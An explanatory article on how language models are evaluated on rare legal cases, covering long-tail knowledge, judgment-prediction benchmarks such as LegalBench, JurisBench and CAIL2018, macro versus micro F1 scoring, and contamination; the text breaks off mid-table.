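# Testing language models on rare legal cases

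## Rare legal cases and how language models are tested on law

Researchers test language models on law by asking them questions with known answers and counting how many they get right. Most of the questions come from professional exams or court records, and a few kinds of dispute and crime make up most of the court records. These common-case benchmarks provide much information about how models handle ordinary cases but little about how they handle unusual ones. A smaller group of experiments tests models on unusual cases: crimes that courts hardly ever try, decisions that hardly anyone cites, cases from countries whose law barely appears online, and prosecutions that end in acquittal.

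A large language model is a computer program that learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It answers a question one piece at a time, using the patterns it learned in training.

Language models learn frequently mentioned facts better than rare ones. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain that the adjustment a fact makes to a model's internal numbers during training is, on average, proportional to how often the fact occurs in the text. A rarely mentioned fact makes few adjustments, and later training on more common material easily overwrites them. When asked about such a fact, a model often gives a fluent but false answer when it should say it doesn't know. In law, the studies reviewed in the paper found models that did well on bar exam questions but made things up about local statutes, the procedural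 rules of lower courts and infrequently cited decisions.

### What a case asks for

A court has to find the rule, apply it to the facts and reach an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives an example. A trustee, who holds property for somebody else's benefit, wrongly gives it away, and the beneficiary sues the recipient. The court may rule that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust and without paying for it must give it back. Under that rule, those three facts decide the case, even if the recipient acted in good faith.

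Suppose that in a later case the recipient has already used the property as security for a loan. The later court may treat that fact as decisive and let the recipient keep the property. Lawyers call this distinguishing the earlier case. A system that relied only on the similarity between the two cases would get the second one wrong.

Courts reason this way in countries such as England and the United States, where earlier decisions bind later courts. In China, where many of the experiments on rare cases come from, judges start from legislation, but the extra fact can cause the same trouble because someone still has to decide whether the relevant article of the law covers it.

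In most legal cases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the parties agree about the law and disagree about who did what. Tests of language models usually supply the facts as the judge summarised them, so they leave out settling factual disputes, which is a large part of what real courts do.

### The long tail, and what "rare" can mean

Legal cases follow a long-tailed distribution, in which a few kinds are very common and many others are each rare and together make up a small share of the total. For *ChJGBench*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026) drew 3,462 judgments from China's official online repository, but they did not sample directly from the records because frequent categories would have crowded out the rest. By contrast, some earlier dataset builders excluded every charge with fewer than about a hundred cases. Court records are also biased because they omit disputes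 that settle and judgments that courts do not publish.

"Rare" has at least five meanings in this literature, and a case can be rare in one of them and ordinary in the others.

- An infrequent case type. The category itself seldom turns up. For civil disputes the category is the cause of action, the heading under which a court files the dispute (inheritance, say). For crimes it is the charge, the named crime of which a defendant stands accused.
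- A little-known decision. The dispute may be a perfectly ordinary one about a contract. What is scarce is text that mentions the decision.
- A poorly documented jurisdiction. A quarrel between landlord and tenant is an everyday matter, but a model may have seen almost nothing about how one particular country handles it.
- An infrequent outcome, such as an acquittal on a charge for which courts nearly always convict.
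- A question that no court has settled. Here there may be no single right answer for a model to match. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2019), in *Reasoning with Legal Cases*, writing before today's language models, expected that there would always be limits to building systems that can handle novel situations.

In the plainest sense of the term, a rare legal case is one of a kind that seldom appears in court records. Even in this sense, experimenters count rarity differently, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing what they counted. A kind of case can also be rare in court but common in text. One of the best-known decisions in English-speaking law concerns a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposing snail in it. Such cases seldom reach court, but law students read about this one often, and it presumably appears many times in the training text of every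 large language model.

Rare cases can be easy. If a statute makes it a crime to destroy a border marker, and the defendant destroyed one, naming the charge takes little skill, however seldom it comes up. Other features can make even a common case hard. *AR-BENCH* (2026), a test of whether models can find and correct errors in judgments, lists two long-standing difficulties for prediction systems: charges that are easily confused with each other, and numbers such as prison terms and sums of money. Crowe, in *Not-So-Easy Cases*, grades cases as easy, not-so-easy or hard by how far the judge's intuitive grasp of facts and law yields a clear outcome, regardless of how often such cases arise.

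In *Beyond Transsubstantivity*, Gelbach (2024) measured how intensely the parties fought in more than 500,000 US federal civil cases by counting the entries in each case's court log. Patent cases were much more likely than contract cases to be extremely intense, but many patent cases ended with little activity. Contract cases are so much more common that the data contain nearly twice as many highly intense contract cases as patent ones. Intensity is only a rough measure of legal difficulty, because rich companies determined to fight can generate many filings in a simple case. Still, the category of a case is a poor guide to how demanding it will be, and a model may do worse on rare cases because they are rare, because they happen to be harder, or both.

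### Predicting judgments

Many of the experiments use legal judgment prediction, a task in which the system predicts a court's decision from a description of the facts. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (Cui, Shen and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to the 1950s, when researchers used 26 factual elements to predict US Supreme Court decisions on the right to counsel. They fitted the method on 14 cases and tested it on another 14. The survey lists 31 datasets in six languages.

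The required output depends on the branch of law. In a Chinese criminal case, the system must usually give the applicable articles of the statute, the charge and the penalty. The articles point to the charge, and both limit the sentence. In a civil case, it must typically give the applicable articles and say whether the court rejects, partly supports or fully supports the plaintiff's claims. Requiring an exact match for a prison term or a fine would be harsh, so testers often give partial credit for close predictions. To score a fine, *ChJGBench* divides the difference between the predicted and true amounts by the larger amount, then subtracts the result from 1. A prediction of 12,000 yuan against a true fine of 18,000 therefore earns 0.67.

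Researchers have two main ways of helping a model with such tasks, retrieval and fine-tuning. Retrieval means searching for statutes or earlier cases and giving the results to the model, so that it need not rely on memory. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised collection, such as past judgments with their outcomes.

The task has a weakness that affects common and rare cases alike. The "facts" usually come from the judgment itself, which a judge wrote after deciding the case, so the wording can reveal the outcome. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied this with 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. They gave a language model 5,000 three-word phrases, and it picked out 200 that seemed to reveal the outcome, such as "respondents failed to". A simple classifier that saw only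 those phrases predicted outcomes better than law PhD students who had read the case summaries.

The list of phrases was rough. A law professor who checked a sample of 30 agreed with the language model on only 53% of them. When the researchers removed the 200 phrases and retrained the classifier, it performed almost as well as before, so it had other signals to use. Some of those may be legitimate, and others may be leaks that the list missed. Either way, a good score in judgment prediction can come from something other than legal reasoning.

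### How a score can hide the tail

Suppose a model must name the category of each of 100 test cases, of which 90 are disputes over loans and 10 are disputes over ending an adoption. It labels all 90 loan disputes correctly but only 2 of the adoption disputes, and it mislabels the other 8 as loan disputes.

Accuracy is the share of test items answered correctly, here 92%. That sounds fine. The trouble shows only when one looks at each category separately, with three further measures:

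- Precision: of the cases that the model put in the category, the share that belong there.
- Recall: of the cases that belong in the category, the share that the model put there.
- F1: a combination of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low whenever either of them is low.

| Category | Cases | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan disputes | 90 | 90/98 = 0.92 | 90/90 = 1.00 | 0.96 |
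| Adoption disputes | 10 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/10 = 0.20 | 0.33 |

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores, so each category counts equally whatever its size. Here it is about 0.65, compared with an accuracy of 0.92. A micro average pools the right and wrong answers from all categories before computing the score, so the big category dominates again. When every case has exactly one correct label and the model gives exactly one, micro-F1 equals accuracy.

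A model that answered "loan dispute" every time would get every adoption case wrong, but its accuracy would drop by only two points, to 90%. Its macro-F1 would fall to 0.47.

Definitions of metrics need checking, though. The accuracy formula in Cui and colleagues' paper also counts every category the model correctly did not choose as a correct answer. With 200 charges, a model that chose the wrong charge in every case would score 99%.

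Micro-F1 and macro-F1 differ just as much in real data. In Cui and colleagues' figures for German-language cases at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, always guessing the more common outcome gives a micro-F1 of 80.3 (out of 100) and a macro-F1 of 44.5. One of the stronger trained models scores 77.1 and 68.5, so it does worse than always guessing that outcome on micro-F1 but much better on macro-F1. Lawformer, an older Chinese legal language model, scored 95.4 on micro-F1 and 72.1 on macro-F1 at predicting criminal charges.

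Macro-F1 is noisier than accuracy when a test has few rare cases, so a lucky guess can be mistaken for progress. If the model in the example had recognised one more adoption dispute, its accuracy would have risen by one point and its macro-F1 by nearly seven.

Another remedy is to use a balanced test set, which has about the same number of cases from each category, however common they are in court. With 50 cases of each kind and the same success rates, the model above would score 60% instead of 92%. *LegalEvolver* (2026) uses a balanced set of 3,000 Chinese criminal cases, sampled evenly across 201 charges. Hu and colleagues balance the categories only partly. They take the square root of each category's share, rescale the results to add up to 100%, and mix them with the original shares, giving 70% of the weight to the rescaled shares and 30% to the originals. In the loan and adoption example,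 this would raise the adoption cases from 10% of the test to about 20%.

The most direct measure is the rare-case gap, the difference between a model's score on common cases and its score on rare ones. In the example, the gap in recall is 80 points. Experiments with free-text answers often measure the hallucination rate instead, which is the share of answers that state something false about the law or a case.

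### A score and a competence

Psychologists say a test has construct validity to the extent that its scores are evidence for what people claim it measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. About half of the benchmarks offered some evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. More than a quarter included items chosen because the data were easy to get.

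When a mathematics exam forbids calculators, the examiners pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will handle large numbers. A legal test built from exam questions or common disputes could mislead in the same way. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, argue that exam answers and prediction accuracy are not enough to assess a model for legal work, partly because a correct result can rest on bad reasoning. Still, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself.

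For someone with an unusual legal problem, competence means an ability that carries over to unfamiliar cases. Is a high score on common cases, or on a broad collection of legal tasks such as LegalBench, enough to conclude that a model has this ability?

A model that scores well on common cases might also do well on rare ones. A lawyer who has never handled a border-marker case can look up the relevant article of law and apply it, and a model that had learned to do the same would not need to have seen such a case before. But a model could also score well by learning which answers usually go with familiar facts. The two models would score similarly on common cases, but the second should do worse on rare ones. In one Chinese test, *ASP2LJ* (2025), models did worse the rarer the cases were.

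A drop like that does not prove that the model cannot reason, because it may never have learned the article. A good lawyer who didn't know the article and couldn't look it up would fail too. Bean and colleagues recommend testing background knowledge separately when a benchmark is meant to measure something else. In law, researchers can do this by giving the model the right article and measuring how much of the drop remains.

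## What current models score on standard legal tests

On LegalBench, a large collection of legal tasks, the best models now answer almost nine in ten questions correctly. In a blind comparison of answers to contract law questions, professors preferred the AI's answer to another professor's three times out of four. How well these results apply to unusual legal problems depends on how each test works.

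### What LegalBench contains

In August 2022, researchers from Stanford and elsewhere asked lawyers and legal scholars to contribute tasks that tested either an interesting legal skill or a practical use of language models. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains the resulting 162 tasks, drawn from 36 sources. Some rework existing datasets, others use previously unreleased data that scholars had coded by hand for their own research, and contributors wrote the rest for the project.

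In each task, the model answers one kind of question about many texts, 563 on average. The tasks cover six types of reasoning. The scores below are for GPT-4, the strongest of the 20 models the team tested in 2023.

| Type | Tasks | Example | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | 17 | Does this forum post raise a question about welfare benefits? | 82.9 |
| Rule-recall | 5 | What must people show before they can sue as a class? | 59.2 |
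| Rule-conclusion | 12 | Given this rule, which body of law governs the sale of a bicycle? | 89.9 |
| Rule-application | the same 12 | Explain how the rule leads to that answer. | 82.2 (explanations without errors) |
| Interpretation | 118 | Does this clause let one party inspect the other's books? | 75.2 |
| Rhetorical understanding | 10 | Does this sentence from a judicial opinion define a term? | 79.4 |

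GPT-4 scored highest when the prompt supplied the rule and 30 points lower, its worst result, when the model had to supply it. The tasks differ in other ways too, so supplying the rule may not explain the whole gap. But a person with an unusual problem usually needs someone to find the rule, and only 5 of the 162 tasks test that. If every task counts equally in the average, a model could drop 30 points on all five and lose less than one point overall.

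Contracts and corporate law account for 116 of the 162 tasks. Of these, 38 come from one collection of commercial contracts and 34 from a collection of merger agreements. Guha and colleagues attribute this to how common and commercially important such documents are. Crime and family disputes appear mostly in posts from an online legal advice forum, and the model only has to say whether each post concerns that area of law. Across the full set, 112 tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing would get about half of the questions in those tasks right.

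The benchmark is also deliberately limited. Nearly all of it concerns US law, the texts are short, and every question has an objectively correct answer. No task tests reasoning by analogy from earlier cases, the kind used in the trustee example. Guha and colleagues sort their tasks by type of reasoning, not by how often the legal problem arises, so a LegalBench score does not show whether a model does worse on rare cases. They warn that the tasks do not generalise to all legal reasoning and advise anyone who wants to use a model in practice to collect their own test data.

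### A crowded leaderboard

The testing company Vals AI runs new models on these tasks. On its *LegalBench* leaderboard of October 1, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is first with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. The tenth model is only 1.7 points behind the first.

A model's age also makes little difference to its score. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, is in sixth place, a point and a half behind the leader. An experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025 scores 84.32%. Models improved much more at other work over those eighteen months, so LegalBench probably no longer measures most of the improvement. The overall percentage doesn't show whether the remaining 11 or 12% of questions are hard or the answer key is wrong or debatable in places.

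Either way, a lead of half a point is a poor reason to trust one model over another with a strange case.

### Professors compare answers blind

LegalBench avoids questions on which reasonable lawyers might differ. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) wanted to include such questions in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*. They recruited 16 professors from 14 US law schools who all taught contract law from the same casebook, a textbook built around court decisions. Each professor wrote questions like those first-year students ask after class. The researchers picked 40: ten about a particular case or statute, ten about a doctrine, ten that applied the law to new facts and ten about policy.

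Each professor then answered ten questions someone else had written, spending about three minutes on each and doing no research. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions. NotebookLM uses largely the same model as Gemini 2.5 Pro but could look things up in the casebook. Finally, the professors read pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the one in each pair they would rather give a student.

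The 16 judges made 2,918 such choices. When choosing between an AI answer and a professor's, they picked the AI's 75% of the time, and all 16 preferred the AI overall. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as likely to harm a student's learning, compared with 12.1% of the professors' answers. Longer answers won more often, but length and other features of style explained only part of the AI's lead.

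This is good evidence that a model from 2025 could answer ordinary contract questions about as well as the best professors in the group could off the top of their heads. Gemini won 74% of the comparisons on new facts and 77% of those on particular cases and statutes, so memory alone doesn't explain its performance. Gemini also led on questions that the professors had labelled as having no clear rule or precedent, although the number of comparisons varied a lot between labels. Newer models may do better still. With another language model as the judge, Claude Opus 4.7 came first and every AI system beat the average professor.

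Julian Nyarko, who led the research, stresses in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that many of the questions required applying complex material to new situations. That's fair, but new facts in a familiar field don't make a case rare. The researchers had asked the professors to avoid niche topics, and contract law is a compulsory first-year course at many US law schools, so models have a large literature on it to learn from.

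The method would also need changes before anyone could use it on rare cases. A contracts professor will usually notice a false statement about standard doctrine but could easily miss one about an obscure statute, especially in a fluent answer, so the judges would have to check the law. A win rate is also relative, so if both answers to a question about salvage at sea were wrong, one would still win.

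NotebookLM, which had access to the casebook, lost to plain Gemini in about 60% of their direct comparisons. Even on questions that the casebook answered, NotebookLM won only 42% of the comparisons. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Gemini may already have learned enough first-year contract law in training for the book to add little, or that so much extra text interfered with NotebookLM's answers. If the first explanation is right, the result is not evidence against retrieval for rare cases, where the model is much less likely to have learned the law in training.

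### From exam questions to court cases

*LegalScope* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether exam results carry over to real cases by giving the same 28 models both exam questions and tasks based on court judgments. The exam half has 861 questions, 603 from the United States and the rest from China, the United Kingdom and Australia. The case half uses 138 legal issues drawn from 56 Chinese judgments with the names removed. Each issue has two prompts, one asking the model to defend the court's handling of it and the other to argue against it, so a model can't do well just by guessing who won.

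In the half of the test based on cases, the model receives a summary of the facts and must choose the applicable law from memory. An automatic grader, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, gives each answer 0 to 4 points on three criteria: whether the cited law bears on the issue, whether the answer keeps to the facts and instructions, and whether the conclusion follows. The grader compares exam answers with a reference solution. The researchers convert both sets of scores to a scale of 0 to 100.

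The average was 72.6 on exams and 73.0 on cases. The case average depends on how strict the marking is, so these results don't show that real cases are no harder than exams. On one set of 200 answers, the first marking scheme gave an average of 76.8, a stricter one gave 56.3, and the final one gave 71.3.

Models that do well on the exam half mostly do well on the case half too. The correlation was 0.817, where 1 would mean that case scores rise exactly in line with exam scores and 0 would mean no such relationship. With only 28 models, the estimate is rough, and the 95% interval runs from 0.56 to 0.93. Very weak models can also inflate a correlation like this. In a side analysis of 14 models, the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.62 when the researchers left out one small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

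Some models changed places between the two halves, but the lawyers who checked the grading didn't always agree with the machine:

| Model | Exams, automatic | Cases, automatic | Cases, lawyers (10 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 High | 88.0 | 92.8 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 85.6 | 82.9 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.6 | 73.6 | 82.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 75.8 | 83.1 | 80.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash's automatic scores are nearly nine points higher than GLM-5.3's on exams and more than nine points lower on cases. The two lawyers put Gemini slightly ahead on cases as well, though they marked only ten prompts. The automatic grader gave GPT-5.4 Mini, a model from its own family, 91.7 on those ten. Across all human-checked answers, the correlation between human and automatic marks was 0.91 for exams but only 0.31 for cases. The overall link between exam and case scores is therefore fairly believable, but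 the claim that particular models rank in a different order on exams and cases depends heavily on a grader that lawyers often disagree with.

One prompt asks whether a court was right to refuse a second expert appraisal in a medical malpractice dispute. Qwen3 235B cited relevant law and argued well, but it claimed that the first appraisers had reviewed the patient's electrocardiograms and emergency records, a review the prompt doesn't mention. The model got full marks for its citations and 1 out of 4 for keeping to the facts.

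Even with better grading, LegalScope couldn't show how far models' scores drop on rare cases, because a correlation only compares models with each other. If every model scored 30 points lower on rare cases than on common ones, the correlation between the two sets of scores would still be 1. The 56 judgments also aren't a sample of rare cases, since three-quarters of the prompts concern torts (wrongs such as negligence), contracts or crimes.

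### Four stages of a traffic-accident case

A court's work on a case involves several steps, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JurisBench*, followed this through Chinese civil cases. Their main experiment uses 1,000 disputes over liability for traffic accidents, all from judgments published in 2024 or later. The model works through four stages:

1. Name the cause of action from the plaintiff's argument.
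2. Identify what the parties disagree about, once the defendant has replied.
3. Pick out the relevant facts, find the applicable laws and articles, and write the court's reasoning.
4. Work out the sums owed, give the ruling and name the court that would hear an appeal.

Together these produce nine scores. The researchers tested ten general-purpose models and three legal ones. In the first round, they gave each model the correct result of every earlier stage, so each score reflected one stage alone. The figures below are for the general-purpose models on the simplest cases.

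Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall result of the ten models. It scored 0.98 out of 1 on the cause of action and 0.92 on extracting the facts, but only 0.54 on naming the exact articles of law. That was the highest score on that task, where GPT-4o mini scored 0.08 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.05. The cause-of-action score means little because every case in this experiment has the same cause of action, so a model that always answered "traffic accident liability" would have scored 1.

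Chen and colleagues also multiplied the nine scores together and treated the product as a joint success rate. For Gemini 3 Pro, it is 0.079, or about 8%. This figure exaggerates the problem, because some of the scores measure similarity of wording and others measure exact matches, so their product isn't the probability of handling a whole case correctly. Multiplying nine scores also gives a low result even when each score is high. A model that scored 0.9 on all nine would get 0.39.

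In the second round, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Instruct had to build on their own earlier answers, and a score of zero at any step ended the attempt. Gemini first failed at the second stage, identifying the dispute, about half the time. Qwen most often failed first at extracting the facts. Among the attempts that reached the last step, the product of the step scores averaged 7.2% for Gemini and 5.1% for Qwen.

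Traffic accidents are common in civil courts, so rarity doesn't explain these failures. If a model cites the wrong article in a dispute over ending an adoption, the unfamiliar subject may be the cause, but models of this generation also often cited the wrong article in car crash cases. A test on rare cases can show how much rarity adds to the errors only if the same measurement is made on common cases.

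JurisBench also has a broader part, with 2,820 cases spread over 282 causes of action, an average of ten for each. It therefore covers many rare kinds of dispute, as does RareCases, a set of 120 Chinese cases of the least frequent kinds. But in this part of JurisBench the model only has to name the cause of action, which tests how it classifies a dispute, not how it resolves one.

### Immigration law, and percentages that don't subtract

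*Immigration Bench*, which Vals AI built with the Talent Mobility Fund, tests models in one specialist field, US immigration law. Experts wrote its 262 questions from the viewpoints of seven kinds of user, such as employers and university advisers, and a checklist of what a good answer to each must contain. On October 28, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led the 25 models listed. It met 75.4% of the checklist items on average, but it met every item on only 26.3% of the questions.

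Immigration problems are common, so this tests specialist knowledge rather than rare cases. The models met 64.0% of the items about established law but only 7.3% of those about rules from 2025 and 2026. Web search helped, but even the best model using it met only 43.1% of the items on recent rules. New rules resemble rare ones because the training data contains little text about them, and it may contain none if the rules came out after training ended. Vals AI also found that every model was better at explaining the general rules than at working out what they meant for the person asking.

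Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.5% on LegalBench and 75.4% on Immigration Bench, but the 13-point gap doesn't measure the effect of specialisation because the two tests are scored differently. The LegalBench score is the share of questions answered correctly, and most of those questions have two possible answers. The Immigration Bench score is the average share of checklist items that a written answer met. If the same immigration answers counted only when they met the whole checklist, the gap would be 62 points.

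On tests of professional work, two scores for the same answers can be far apart. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) has models produce complete legal documents, such as a report on the contracts of a company that a client wants to buy. In July, Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of the criteria but fully passed only 14.2% of the tasks. The firm reports that OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 met 94.4% of the criteria and fully passed 20.8% of the tasks in November, but the test had been revised by then, so the two models' results aren't comparable. A gap between scores on common and rare cases is therefore informative only if both kinds of case come with the same kind of question and the same marking.

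### Contamination

A test is contaminated when the model's training data includes the test items or texts that give away the answers. A model that has already read how a test case ended has seen the answer, but knowing a statute isn't contamination, because models are meant to learn the law from text.

A model released in 2026 could have been trained on every task in LegalBench. According to the lists that Guha and colleagues published with the benchmark, about 100 of the 162 tasks came from datasets that anyone could already download, and roughly 30 more had appeared online in some form. The rest have been public since 2023. Outsiders can rarely check whether a model was trained on these tasks, because companies disclose little about their training data. Han and colleagues likewise warn that some of their exam questions may be in the models' training data. The Stanford study is less vulnerable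 to this problem because the professors wrote their own questions.

Older, well-known cases are the most likely to be in a model's training data. A judgment from 2010 was available when every current model was trained, but one from last month came too late for models that had already finished training. The outcome of a leading decision may also appear in the data hundreds of times, in later judgments, textbooks and students' notes, while an obscure judgment may appear only once.

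Memorization can create a rare-case gap even when a model is equally able to work out famous and obscure cases. Suppose a model can work out 60% of cases correctly, whether famous or obscure, and also remembers the outcomes of half the famous ones. It will score 80% on the famous cases and 60% on the obscure ones, and the 20-point gap will come entirely from memory.

LegalScope gives weak evidence that models rely on the law they remember. Seventeen of its exam items are set in a fictional US state, where the model must apply the law given in the question instead of the law it knows. The 28 models averaged 64.3 on these items, compared with 74.0 on ordinary California questions. However, the sample is small, and these items may simply be harder.

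The obvious remedy is to use cases that courts decided after the model's training ended. JurisBench partly does this by using judgments from 2024 or later, although several of the models it tested came out in 2025 and could have been trained on some of them. Han and colleagues recommend exam questions collected after a model is final. But the law may also have changed since training, as the immigration results show, so a low score on new material could reflect a new rule rather than an unfamiliar kind of case. The cleanest test item is a recent case under a law that hasn't changed. Traffic accidents supply thousands of these every year, but a crime that courts try once or twice a decade may have none.

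## CAIL2018: how an average over common crimes hides the rare ones

CAIL2018 contains almost 2.7 million Chinese criminal cases, but some crimes are too rare to appear in it. Researchers at Tsinghua University built it with colleagues from China's Supreme People's Court and other institutions for a 2018 competition, the Chinese AI and Law challenge. Many later experiments on predicting criminal charges use it or a reduced version.

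### From court records to test items

Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *CAIL2018*, started with 5,730,302 criminal documents from China's official online repository. They kept only judgments with a single defendant, because several defendants would make prediction much harder. The input is the judge's description of the facts. They used search patterns to extract three labels from the result: the relevant articles of law, the charge and the prison term. In one example, the facts concern a defendant named Hu, and a model has to predict Article 234, intentional injury and 12 months.

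The researchers also removed charges and articles with fewer than 30 cases, and they cite insulting the national flag and escaping from prison as examples of such rare charges. This left 2,676,075 cases, 183 articles and 202 charges. Even the rarest charge in the dataset therefore appeared dozens of times.

The ten most frequent charges cover 79.0% of the cases, and the ten least frequent cover about 0.12%. The other 182 charges cover the remaining 21%.

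The published figure of 0.12% for the ten rarest charges may be too high. It implies about 3,200 cases, or an average of 320 per charge. But a later version of the dataset, which contains about two-thirds of the cases, dropped every charge with fewer than 100 cases, and only 130 of the 202 charges remained. That version also excludes cases with several charges, but that probably doesn't explain the whole discrepancy. The calculations below use 0.12%, and a lower figure would make the effect stronger.

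### The arithmetic of the average

Suppose a test has N cases, of which nᵢ belong to category i, and a model gets a share aᵢ of that category right. It then has n₁a₁ + n₂a₂ + … correct answers in total. Dividing by N gives the overall accuracy:

A = Σ wᵢaᵢ, where wᵢ = nᵢ/N

If the accuracy on one category changes, the overall accuracy changes by that amount times wᵢ, the category's share of the cases.

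If a model that is right 95% of the time on every charge lost all ability to recognise the ten rarest charges, its overall accuracy would fall by 0.0012 × 95, or about 0.11 percentage points, to 94.89%. An improvement of about 0.14 percentage points on the ten most common charges would cancel the loss.

For the same reason, a high score doesn't show how well a model handles rare charges. A model with an accuracy of 97.6% is wrong on 2.4% of cases, twenty times as many as the ten rarest charges contain, so it could have got all of those rare cases wrong or all of them right.

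### What the first models scored

Xiao and colleagues trained three simple text classifiers on 1.7 million of the cases and tested them on the other 965,219. Macro-precision and macro-recall, like macro-F1, are averages in which every charge counts equally.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro-precision | Macro-recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | 94.3 | 50.9 | 39.7 |
| Word weights with a linear classifier | 94.0 | 73.9 | 56.2 |
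| Convolutional neural network (CNN) | 97.6 | 37.0 | 21.4 |

The neural network has the highest accuracy of the three models but by far the lowest macro-recall. A model could get the same macro-recall by recognising every case of 43 charges and no cases of the other 159. Choosing by accuracy would therefore mean picking the worst of the three models for a defendant with an unusual charge.

The competition organisers avoided this by scoring the charge and article tasks on the average of micro-F1 and macro-F1 (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2018, *Overview of CAIL2018*). If a model's F1 on the ten rarest charges fell from 95 to 0, its score would fall by about 2.4 points under this rule, more than twenty times the drop in plain accuracy.

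The best team on charges reached 96.2 on micro-F1 and 83.6 on macro-F1. Many teams had tried to correct the imbalance by repeating rare cases in the training data, leaving out some of the common ones or changing how heavily training penalised errors on rare charges. The final test used 35,922 new judgments, collected after the teams had confirmed their models, so contamination isn't a worry. But if the ten rarest charges kept their 0.12% share, the test included only about 43 cases of them in total.

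CAIL2018 has no civil cases, and its case descriptions are much shorter than real ones. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Lawformer*, therefore built another dataset, CAIL-Long, with 201 criminal charges and 257 civil causes of action. One of the models they tested was BERT, an early language model that researchers fine-tune to sort texts into categories. Its scores show the same pattern in every task:

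| BERT on CAIL-Long | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal charge | 94.8 | 68.2 |
| Articles in criminal cases | 81.5 | 52.9 |
| Civil cause of action | 80.6 | 47.6 |
| Articles in civil cases | 61.7 | 31.6 |

The gap is wider for civil causes of action than for criminal charges, at 33 points compared with about 27. Lawformer, which can read much longer documents than BERT, gained 3.9 points of macro-F1 on charges but only 0.6 points of micro-F1, so a plain average over cases would have hidden most of its improvement.

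However, the difference between the two scores doesn't directly measure how much worse the model does on rare cases. Macro-F1 includes the common charges, and it also depends on precision, which a few false positives can sharply lower for a rare charge. Suppose a test has 10 cases of a rare charge and 100,000 other cases. A model recognises all 10 but also gives that label to 10 of the others. That is only one mistake per 10,000 other cases, but the model's precision on the rare charge falls to 50% and its F1 to 67. A low macro-F1 is therefore a reason to look at the rare charges separately.

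### Datasets without the rarest charges

Most later papers use two reduced versions of CAIL2018: CAIL-small, from the competition's practice stage, and CAIL-big, from its first stage. Xu, Wang and colleagues describe the usual preparation in *Distinguish Confusing Law Articles for Legal Judgment Prediction* (2020). They removed cases with more than one charge or applicable article, then kept only charges and articles with at least 100 cases. They took the cutoff from a method in *Legal Judgment Prediction via Topological Learning* (Zhong, Guo and colleagues, 2018).

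| Dataset | Cases | Minimum per charge | Charges left |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL2018 | 2,676,075 | 30 | 202 |
| CAIL-big | 1,773,099 | 100 | 130 |
| CAIL-small | 128,368 | 100 | 119 |
| Criminal-S | 77,046 | more than 10 | 149 |

The last dataset comes from the same court repository but not from CAIL2018. Cui and colleagues also list stricter selections, including three datasets with only 20 charges each.

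A charge at the 100-case cutoff makes up about one in 18,000 cases in CAIL-big but about one in 1,300 in CAIL-small. The cutoff can therefore remove charges from CAIL-small that are far from the rarest.

A cutoff is reasonable because, with only 30 cases of a charge to divide between training and testing, a model has little to learn from and testers have almost nothing to measure. But the cutoff also removes the charges for which macro-F1 would be most useful. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested BERT on charges in *Distinguish Confusion in Legal Judgment Prediction via Revised Relation Knowledge*. It scored 97.1 on accuracy and 89.4 on macro-F1 in CAIL-big, and 87.5 and 85.7 in CAIL-small, where the gap was less than two points. On CAIL-Long, which has 201 charges, the gap was 27 points. The datasets differ in other ways, such as the amount of training data, so the cutoff may not explain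 all of the difference between these gaps. Still, a reader who saw only the CAIL-small figures would have little reason to suspect a problem with rare charges.

The GLARE and LegalEvolver papers, which present two newer prediction systems, instead resampled CAIL2018 to give rare charges a larger share of the test.

### Scores by frequency

In *Few-Shot Charge Prediction with Discriminative Legal Attributes*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2018) designed a model for charges with few training examples. They defined ten legal attributes by hand, and the model learned to judge whether each one applied to a case while also predicting the charge. Because different charges share attributes, a model that has seen only a handful of cases of a rare charge may still have seen thousands of cases with one or another of that charge's attributes.

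They also divided the charges into low, medium and high frequency bands. Xu and colleagues repeated this comparison in 2024 on Criminal-S, with 49 charges in the low band, 51 in the medium band and 49 in the high band. The last three columns show the macro-F1 within each band. HARNN is an ordinary neural text classifier, Few-Shot is Hu and colleagues' model, and D-LADAN is Xu and colleagues' own.

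| Model | Accuracy, all cases | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 91.9 | 15.2 | 45.8 | 78.0 |
| HARNN | 92.7 | 32.6 | 55.0 | 83.3 |
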